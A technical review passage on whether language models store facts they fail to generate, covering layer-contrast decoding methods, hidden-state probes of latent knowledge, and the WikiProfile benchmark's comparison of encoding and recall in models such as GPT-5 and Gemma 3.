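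In multiple-choice tasks, the models raised all the valid options to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network and selected one of them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by patching. They took a hidden state from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it while the model was answering a question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when the state was inserted in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted in a late one.

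These results support the half of DoLa's premise that says models make factual choices in their later layers, as Chuang and colleagues observed with "Wole Soyinka". But it doesn't follow that the wrong answer is already present in the earlier layers. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which wrong answers also rose late. Just before Llama-2-7B produced "Sun", the first part of Sun Yat-sen's name, the probabilities of "Li", "Ma", "Lin" and "Chen" were also rising sharply in the upper layers. A late rise seems to indicate that a token is a name, but not that it is the right one.

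The dispute is not entirely settled. The plain logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so a sudden joint rise may partly reflect when hidden states take on a format that the output map can handle. Gupta and colleagues' main results on factual recall are for correct answers, so they don't show when a wrong answer begins to rise. The reason for the joint rise matters little for DoLa, however, because DoLa contrasts layers using the same plain readout, and the contrast can't help if that readout contains no useful difference between the candidates.

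### Other ways to make the contrast

Researchers have responded by looking for a better signal in the model's intermediate layers. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) lists a family of such methods, including versions for models that process images.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found that the early layers contribute little. Over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the early-layer distribution that DoLa used in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 11.76 for a uniform distribution over the model's 128,256 tokens. On average, fewer than one of the early-layer distribution's top 25 tokens was also in the final layer's top 25.

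PruneCD compares the full model with a copy that skips a few layers but still runs through to the end. The skipped layers are those that, when removed one at a time, reduced performance the most on TruthfulQA validation questions. The copy still makes sensible predictions, sharing an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. PruneCD raises a token's score if the full model gives it much more probability than the copy does. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised MC1 from 38.6% to 42.8%, but exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA rose only from 67.0% to 67.5%.

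*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's logit across the upper layers and extends it to an imaginary layer beyond the last. Suppose "Olympia" has logits of 8, 10 and 12 in layers 30 to 32, and "Seattle" has 13 in all three. "Seattle" leads at layer 32, the last layer, but "Olympia" would lead at an imaginary layer 33, with 14 to 13.

He et al. included a control that many such studies lack: they applied the plausibility filter without contrast or extrapolation. On Qwen2.5-7B, DeLTa raised TriviaQA accuracy from 39.1% to 44.1%, and the filter alone also gave 44.1%. Across three models, DeLTa never scored above the filter on TriviaQA or Natural Questions, and DoLa always scored below it on TriviaQA. The filter always keeps the top token, so the gain presumably came from excluding improbable tokens that sampling would sometimes draw, which truncation samplers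 also exclude. DeLTa is more promising for reasoning than for recall, since it scored 3 to 6 points above the filter on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

The most recent variant keeps DoLa's contrast but chooses the early layer by its attention pattern. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) tried choosing the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, the layer that spreads attention most widely, and the layer that concentrates it most. With the most concentrated layer, LLaMA-7B scored 62.8% on MC2, compared with 56.5% for DoLa. MC1 was slightly lower than DoLa's, and on FACTOR the best improvement over DoLa was 2 points.

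Their analysis also shows that DoLa's choice of layer varies less than its design suggests. On TruthfulQA, it picked layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, the lowest available, more than 80% of the time. This would be expected if the layer that differs most from the final layer is simply the least developed.

Using the original evaluation protocol, Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa raised Mistral-7B's MC1 score from 30.8% to 35.1%, whereas Da Silva and colleagues found no change. The length bias in that protocol may explain the difference, and it could also inflate the scores of the attention-based rules.

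### From ranking answers to writing them

In multiple-choice TruthfulQA, a program feeds the model each option and adds up the scores of its tokens. The model never has to generate the opening words of the right option itself, and no early mistake can affect the rest of the answer. If the right option has a probability of one in a million and the best wrong option two in a million, a decoding method that swaps the two probabilities earns full credit, even though the model would almost certainly write neither option in free generation.

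Results on multiple-choice questions and written answers often diverge. ITI raised Alpaca's multiple-choice accuracy by 4 points, from 27.8% to 31.9%, but raised its score on written answers by nearly 33 points. Results also diverged for END, Wu and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to tokens whose probability grows sharply in the upper layers. The table compares END with DoLa and PruneCD, using Yu and colleagues' results for the latter two. All figures are percentages, and the first three columns are from TruthfulQA.

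| Method and model | MC1 | Written: true | Written: true and informative | TriviaQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 → 38.7 | 88.9 → 79.1 | 37.3 → 52.6 | 67.0 → 67.3 |
| PruneCD, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 → 42.8 | 88.9 → 92.8 | 37.3 → 79.0 | 67.0 → 67.5 |
| END, Llama-2-7B-chat | 33.5 → 34.4 | 58.4 → 66.7 | 39.4 → 61.2 | 44.4 → 46.9 |

The combined score rises by 15 to 42 points, but much of the gain comes from models answering questions where they used to decline or say little. With END, refusals fell from 20.3% to 5.5%. DoLa raised the Llama model's combined score even though the model's answers became less truthful.

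TriviaQA is the better test of recall, since its questions require a specific name or fact and a refusal earns no credit. Gains on it are between 0.3 and 2.5 points. A multiple-choice gain on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a model will write more correct facts, and a gain in the combined score may mostly come from the model refusing less often.

### Was the knowledge already there?

None of these methods looks anything up, so every corrected answer may already have been in the weights. The best argument for this is that ITI adds the same vectors whatever the question, and a few dozen fixed vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. Li and colleagues also found the directions on one half of the questions and tested them on the other. They showed that the shift can be written permanently into the model's bias terms, a small edit to the weights that could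 hardly add many facts.

But a fixed shift can change the kind of answer a model gives. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly popular beliefs, and a general push away from popular beliefs would improve the score without any new recall. (Li and colleagues also point to a gap of about 40 points between how often a probe recognised true answers and how often the model wrote them. Guessing already gives such a probe 50%, so the gap is not a direct measure of unused knowledge.)

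A corrected answer is better evidence that the model had stored the fact when the answer is hard to guess. LLaMA-33B gave July 4, 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, but with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2. A model that had never learned that date would be unlikely to produce it. It is much easier to answer correctly by chance that one need not wait 24 hours to report a missing person. Even for hard answers, researchers would need to count the correct answers that a method makes wrong, since any change to the rankings will fix a few errors by luck.

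*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings of layer contrast on 200 questions that models got confidently wrong and 200 that they got confidently right. Among settings that kept at least 97% of the right answers, the best had a net gain of two to four answers. Stronger contrasts lost many more right answers, and one setting on Qwen-8B kept only 1% of them. The paper's explanation is that the intermediate layers hold no concentrated signal for rarely mentioned facts.

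DoLa's failure to produce a fact doesn't show that the weights lack it, because DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. If a wrong first name has a probability of 60%, DoLa discards everything below 6%, including a right name at 1% that would have led to the correct answer. Contrasting layers also cannot correct a falsehood learned in training, as Chuang and colleagues acknowledge. The upper layers may promote the false answer as strongly as they would a true one, and DoLa would then make it more likely.

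## Facts a model ranks correctly but does not say

One way to test whether a model stores an answer that it almost never begins to write is to supply the complete answer and check whether the model scores it above wrong ones. Decoding methods such as DoLa can't show this. Gekhman and colleagues ran the test with answers to about 1,700 questions and found that a probe on the model's hidden states ranked the answers much better than its output probabilities did. On some questions, the probe ranked the true answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. They conclude that models store facts they do not express. Other studies of similar probes suggest that this is true of some of these answers but perhaps not all, because a probe can also score a true answer highly for reasons unrelated to the fact.

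### Knowledge as a share of pairs

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method S, which is any procedure that uses the model to give a number to an answer. For one question, they form every possible pair of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one. Then

K = number of pairs in which S(correct) > S(incorrect) ÷ number of pairs

A perfect ranking gives K = 1, and a random order gives 0.5 on average. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

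They compared four scoring methods:

- P(a|q) is the probability that the model generates the complete answer a after question q.
- P_norm(a|q) is the nth root of P(a|q) for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.
- P(True) comes from asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct. It is the probability of the reply "correct" when the only alternative is "incorrect".
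- The probe's score is a linear classifier's estimate, from a hidden state, that the answer is correct.

The table shows their scores for Gemma-2-9B on the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
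| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and K is the fraction in which the correct answer scores higher. By plain probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure.

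K does not measure how far apart the scores are. All six of the probe's scores are below 0.5, so a cut-off at 0.5 would reject both correct answers even though K is perfect. Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, so a probe that merely favoured such answers would do well here.

The definition of hidden knowledge compares two classes of scoring method. External methods, such as the first three in the list, may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods may use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method's average K exceeds that of every external method by a statistically significant margin.

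### A thousand answers per question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. The questions ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. They chose these relations because each question has a single clear answer that is hard to guess. (There are about 200 national capitals but billions of possible spouses.)

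For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. More samples would have added little, since the last 200 added only 0.003 to the total probability covered for Mistral's answers about authors. Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from a different family, marked each answer by comparing it with the gold answer. In a human check, 91% to 100% of the answers it marked correct were correct, depending on the relation. The gold answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it.

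The probe's input is the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. It was trained on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. Each question supplied one correct example, the greedy answer, and one incorrect example, drawn from 200 samples at temperature 2. If the training set had included questions that the model gets wrong, most correct answers would have come from familiar questions and most incorrect ones from unfamiliar questions. The probe could then have learned to recognise familiar questions, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

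### Right answers that never came up

On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, and was significant for all 12 combinations of model and relation.

P(True) was the best external method every time, so even judged by their outputs, the models were better at recognising correct answers than at generating them. Hidden knowledge, as defined here, excludes anything that P(True) detects. But an answer that the model accepts but would hardly ever write is just as relevant to the question of storage versus decoding.

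On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the gold answer was added to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions. The figure is 7.2% counting only questions where no correct answer came up in any wording and the gold answer had a probability below 1%.

Chance probably can't explain this. The true answer ranked first on nine per cent of all questions, which is about a sixth of those on which every sample was wrong. If each of those questions had ten different wrong candidates, a random order would put the true answer first one time in 11. With fifty wrong candidates, it would do so one time in 51.

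The researchers also used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
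| Probe's choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's choice, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing answers with the probe raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding, a relative gain of 12%. Picking the most probable complete answer, which requires no access to hidden states, achieved nearly half of that gain (1.1 points). Adding the gold answer to the candidate list would bring a further relative gain of 40%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

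Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point from the probe. K counts every pair, including those far down the list, whereas the probe's choice depends only on which answer ranks first. A model can therefore have a lot of hidden knowledge by this definition without many of its answers being recoverable.

### What training adds to the probe

The probe is the only one of the four methods that learned from labelled examples. It can't have learned the test answers, because the researchers removed the test questions from the training set, and a linear probe on these models has only a few thousand weights. The correct training example was always the greedy answer and the incorrect one came from very random sampling, so a probe that had learned only how probable an answer is would rank a never-sampled answer near the bottom, not at the top.

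But the probe may have learned in training what correct answers tend to look like. The researchers removed repeated questions but not repeated answers, and a big record label is the right answer for many artists. The three external methods could not learn such patterns. The definition also requires the probe to outperform every possible external method, and the researchers tested only three. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same 2,000 questions with only output probabilities as input.

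Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that on logic problems the outputs contain most of what a probe can read. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were invalid, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its hidden states nevertheless reached an AUROC of 0.964. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. (K is the same idea applied within a single question.)

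The model's logit for "YES" minus its logit for "NO" scored 0.887 without any training. This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was always above zero, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the cut-off from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the logits almost disappeared, with the probe scoring 0.989 and the logits 0.980.

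A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change its value. Logic problems do not test recall, because the prompt contains everything the model needs.

Another control by Villuri and colleagues, which is more relevant to facts, removed the premises and left only the conclusion. A probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with premises, so about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing was available from the conclusion alone. Gekhman and colleagues did not run the equivalent test, which would give the probe each name without the question.

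### Recall that looks the same when it is wrong

Several studies have looked for signs of truth in models' hidden states. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2023) searched for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without labels. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained classifiers on the hidden states of labelled statements. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) found the strongest signal at the tokens that contain the answer, and used a probe to pick the best of 30 generated answers.

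Some of these results have held up better than others. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods of detecting false answers. On HaluEval, a popular benchmark, a simple text comparison reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model's hidden states, so high scores there are weak evidence about those states. On HaluBench, which uses freely generated answers, Azaria and Mitchell's probe still reached 0.91. On RAGTruth, where an answer is wrong if it departs from a supplied document, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

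Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such probes mostly detect whether the model is drawing on something it learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly say that he worked there and, because of the same association, wrongly say that he was born there.

To test this, they gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. After each answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured the shift in the output distribution using Jensen-Shannon divergence. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

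They then trained separate detectors to tell correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

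A subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, detects unassociated errors almost as well as some of the probes. In the least popular group of subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of the mistakes about well-known people.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected them for depending on the subject as much as correct answers do. The researchers acknowledge this for their attention results, but they found the same pattern in measurements they had not used for the selection. At layer 25, for example, the last-token states of correct answers and associated errors overlapped almost completely, while unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

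The difference between associated and unassociated errors also affected how well LLaMA learned to decline questions. After fine-tuning to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and answer 1,000 that it had got right, it declined 82% of new questions with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors. It also wrongly declined 29.5% of questions that it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions with such errors.

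An AUROC of 0.69 is well above guessing, so the hidden states contain some information about truth beyond recall. These detectors also compare answers to different questions, where the familiarity of the subject is a strong clue. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so a general sense that the subject is familiar can't help the probe, though a specific association still can. For example, a probe that responds to any link between two names may give a high score to an actor's frequent co-star when the question is about the actor's spouse.

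In the Volvo example, the wrong answer "BMW" probably came from this sort of association, yet the probe ranked it second from last. So in this case, at least, the probe wasn't simply detecting the strongest association.

### Clues in the question and clues in the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied where a probe's information comes from. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was false, using 12 models and four question sets. They then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", at every layer up to the one that supplied the probe's input. They classed a case as question-anchored if the probe's prediction flipped, meaning the prediction had depended on information flowing from the question, and as answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

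Two further tests supported the division:

- They took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question. The probe should now judge the answer false. Its verdict changed far more often in question-anchored cases.
- They removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. The probe's estimates shifted a lot in question-anchored cases but hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

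In answer-anchored cases, the probe classifies the answer without using its relation to the question. Even when the classification is correct, it isn't evidence that the model stores the fact.

Question-anchored cases involved more popular subjects, and the models answered them more accurately. Luo and colleagues infer that the probe relies on the question when the model has stored the fact and on patterns in the answer when it hasn't. Some of the difference in accuracy could come from the method. If blocking the question makes a probe more likely to label any answer false, most of the labels that flip will change from "true" to "false", and most answers labeled "true" are correct. This could also explain some of the link with popularity, since models tend to give more correct answers about popular subjects, but it is less likely to explain all of it.

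A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of case from the original hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in three of the models. The researchers used this to build two better detectors. One combines separate probes for the two kinds, and the other adjusts how strongly the answer attends to the question. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
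|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Lowest logit in the answer | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Separate probes | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Adjusted attention | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

P(True) is barely better than guessing here, although it was the best external method in *Inside-Out*. This Llama was not trained to follow instructions, which may make it worse at judging a proposed answer. The measure also differs from the one in *Inside-Out*, because AUROC mixes answers to many questions.

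A detector can have a high average like these and still do poorly on associated errors. In the LLaMA data of Cheang and colleagues, 16% of errors were associated. A detector that scored 0.69 on those and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.89, the same as the ordinary probe on PopQA.

Much of what a probe detects may not be specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using only its hidden states over the question. For two of three models, hidden states from a different model predicted this about as well as the model's own. This seems to be because the same questions are hard for different models, which were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. On questions where only one of two models was right, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about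 5% on facts and none in mathematics. This suggests that the probes detect some of a model's own memory, but that shared difficulty accounts for most of their success.

A probe can also fail on a new kind of question. *DECK* (2026) describes a probe for Llama-3-8B that reached an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA, where it was trained, but 0.44 on SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) reports that probes trained to predict which option the model would choose were often over 90% accurate and outperformed probes trained to identify the correct option.

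### When recognising an answer shows that a fact is stored

Suppose a model has stored that the invented novelist Margaret Ellery was Victorian and that her novel is Victorian, but not that she wrote it. If the other candidates are modern writers, a probe could still rank her name first because only she fits the period.

The choice of wrong answers therefore matters a great deal. Gekhman and colleagues used the model's own wrong guesses, which would probably be Victorian novelists too, making the test much harder than one with random names. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) used a random wrong answer and found that small models ranked the gold answer higher at least 50% of the time in every category, even for book authors and company founders, whom they could hardly ever name. It takes this as a sign that the weights favour the correct answer. But random guessing would also score 50%, and scores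 somewhat above that could come from matching the period or nationality.

A model can also recognise an answer that it would not produce from the question alone. In *Inside-Out*, the probe reads a hidden state computed after the candidate answer has been added to the text. According to Geva and colleagues, the early layers add associated information to a name, so the state over "Margaret Ellery" might contain the title of her novel. If the model had learned to recall the title from her name but not the reverse, the match would appear only once the text included her name. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which models asked reversed questions recognise answers that they cannot generate.

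In such a case, the weights store the fact, but token selection did not discard an answer the model had already retrieved. The hidden states before the first answer token may not have pointed to the answer at all. A high rank for a supplied answer is therefore evidence about storage, and only indirectly about decoding.

One way to check for a stored link would be to keep the candidate and change the subject. If the probe had found a connection between Ellery and her novel, it should score her much lower for another Victorian novel. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping subjects, and their results suggest that probes often do depend on the connection when the subject is well known. But their probes relied more on the answer alone when the subject was obscure, and the questions in *Inside-Out* are mostly obscure, with greedy decoding right on only 21% of them.

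Some of the never-sampled answers that the probe ranked first, on 9% of questions, may therefore be good matches rather than stored facts. The 9% figure may also leave out some stored facts, because a linear probe can detect only what a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers reveals.

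## Stored facts that frontier models fail to recall

A probe needs access to hidden states, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues test for storage using only a model's written output. They give the model a Wikipedia passage that it probably saw in training, cut off just before the fact being tested. If the model can complete the passage but can't answer a plain question about the same fact, they conclude that the weights store the fact and that recall failed.

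By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, but they fail to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Some of that gap arises because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four tests in another set.

### Ten questions about one fact

The benchmark, WikiProfile, treats a fact as a statement linking a subject to an object, where the subject is the one the text mentions first. In the paper's running example, a passage about the band Oasis ends with the venue of its first gig, the Boardwalk club, so Oasis is the subject and the club is the object. Six of the ten questions require the model to write the answer itself.

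| Task | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The passage, up to "on 14 August 1991 at" | the Boardwalk club |
| Contextual question | The passage without its last sentence, then a question about the venue | the Boardwalk club |
| Direct question | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | the Boardwalk club |
| Direct, reworded | "Where was Oasis's first show?" | the Boardwalk club |
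| Reverse question | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | Oasis |
| Reverse, reworded | "Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club?" | Oasis |

The first two tasks, completion and a contextual question, measure encoding. In the completion task, the model continues a passage, as it does in pretraining. A model trained to chat may continue with something true but irrelevant, so the contextual question asks for the fact directly. The next four tasks measure recall, and the last four repeat the recall questions as multiple choice, with three wrong options each.

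Every model answers every question eight times at temperature 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the answers, and the grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

Vague or partly right answers don't count either way. If a model names the Boardwalk five times, another club twice and "Manchester" once, the grade is 5/7, or 0.71. Then a fact is

- encoded if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding tasks;
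- known if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions.

The researchers measure knowledge both with and without reasoning. They measure encoding only without reasoning, because a model that reasons could work out a fact it doesn't store. They use the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either |
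| Recall with reasoning | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

Suppose a model finishes the Oasis passage correctly and answers both direct questions, but names the wrong band when the question starts from the club. The fact is encoded but not known. If reasoning brings up Oasis, the profile is recall with reasoning. If it doesn't, the profile is recall failure, even though the model can say where Oasis first played. A model that can't finish the passage may still get all four questions right after reasoning, perhaps by considering where bands from Manchester tended to start out, and that is inference without encoding. (Facts that a model knows without reasoning but doesn't encode make up less than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers leave them out.)

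### Which facts are in the test

The facts come from the opening sections of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out 33,709 possible objects, and three checks for suitability left 12,031. The researchers took a balanced sample of 5,000 of these and used Gemini again to write questions for them. They dropped a fact if a web search found more than one answer to any of its questions, or if the direct and reverse questions did not form a proper pair.

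That left about 2,200. The researchers inspected the 237 facts on which four leading models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. They also found three errors among 50 further facts that three of the four models got wrong, so a few of the remaining failures probably come from faulty questions.

They chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that even small models would have something to recall. The 95% encoding rate therefore applies to facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. It is little evidence of how often models store other facts, such as the thinly documented details that Pan and colleagues tested.

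### What 13 models store and recall

The models include four sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 and nine closed models from Google and OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of these models.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
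| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes but does not directly recall 26% of the facts, and for GPT-5 the share is 34%. With reasoning, these shares fall to 11% and 12%. Encoding failures are much rarer in both models, so by this count most of their remaining errors are failures of recall.

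In a summary of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* from August 2026, Calderon and Yona conclude that scaling improves storage more than access, and that further gains may come mainly from better use of what models already store. The Gemma figures only partly support this. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts encoded rises from 14% to 76%. Recall failures also rise, from 13% to 32%, but a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall rises from 6% to 47%, so the larger models are also far better at recalling what they store.

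### Either of two, or all four

A model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) and all four recall questions 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Its gap between encoding and recall would be 33 points, about the same as GPT-5's, even though it does equally well on every test.

Calderon and colleagues chose the asymmetry deliberately. They argue that one successful reproduction is enough to show that a fact is stored, while reliable knowledge shouldn't depend on the wording or direction of a question. That is a reasonable definition of robust knowledge, but it classifies facts that a model can state correctly in only one direction as "not known".

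The example overstates the problem because real tests of the same fact are not independent. The paper's separate results for each direction show by how much. The table gives the percentage of encoded facts that models fail when they answer without reasoning. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. A model fails a direction if it fails either wording.

| Failure | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
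|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 13 | 17 |
| Reverse questions | 19 | 26 |
| At least one direction | 26 | 35 |
| Both directions | about 6 | 8 to 9 |

GPT-5 recalls 83% of encoded facts in the direct direction and 74% in reverse, but it knows only 65%, because knowing a fact requires both. If its failures in the two directions were independent, it would know 61% (0.83 × 0.74). If it also failed in reverse on every fact it failed directly, it would know 74%. The actual figure is much closer to independence, so GPT-5 mostly fails on different facts in the two directions, and requiring both considerably widens the gap between encoded and known facts.

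The direct questions are a fairer comparison with the encoding tasks because they require the same answer and differ mainly in leaving out the surrounding passage. By this comparison, the two models fail to recall 13 to 17% of the facts they encode, about half of the headline gap. Some of these failures could still come from requiring correct answers to both wordings.

To check whether wording matters, the researchers ran 104 statistical tests across models and question types. They found no significant difference between questions close to the Wikipedia text and more conversational ones. But these tests compare overall success rates, so they would find no difference in the example above, where each wording would succeed 90% of the time but only 81% of facts would pass both.

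Their other checks support the results without touching this rule:

- Raising the bar from more than half of the gradable answers to practically all of them, for encoding and recall alike, lowers GPT-5's encoding rate only to about 91%. Direct recall falls much further, from 62% to 47%.
- A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 98.2% of 4,160 answers. This matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the questions and was one of the models under test.
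- Three ways of handling partly right answers gave similar profiles.
- With eight samples per question, the overall success rates were stable to within half a percentage point.

Researchers could show how much of the gap depends on the definition of recall by also reporting the profiles with recall defined as success on any two of the four questions, or on the direct questions alone.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

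Encoding could also be overestimated if the restored passage lets a model guess. The Oasis passage mentions that the band formed in Manchester, so a model that has never linked Oasis with the Boardwalk might complete the sentence by naming a well-known Manchester club and sometimes be right.

The researchers tried to prevent this when choosing the objects. In their instructions to Gemini, they reject "South Africa" as the completion of a sentence saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg, because the city gives away the country. But they also ask for passages that strongly suggest a single answer, which makes guessing easier. For example, they rate "banana plants" as an excellent choice after a clause that calls Panama disease a plant disease, but a reader who had never heard of the disease might guess bananas from the word "Panama".

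Many of the answers are harder to guess. Another passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three founding members and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. Nothing in it points to Paterson in particular. Gemma 3 1B can write fluent English but encodes only 14% of the facts, so fluency alone isn't enough to guess most of the answers. A larger model would still guess better, because it has stored more about Manchester's clubs and Scottish bassists.

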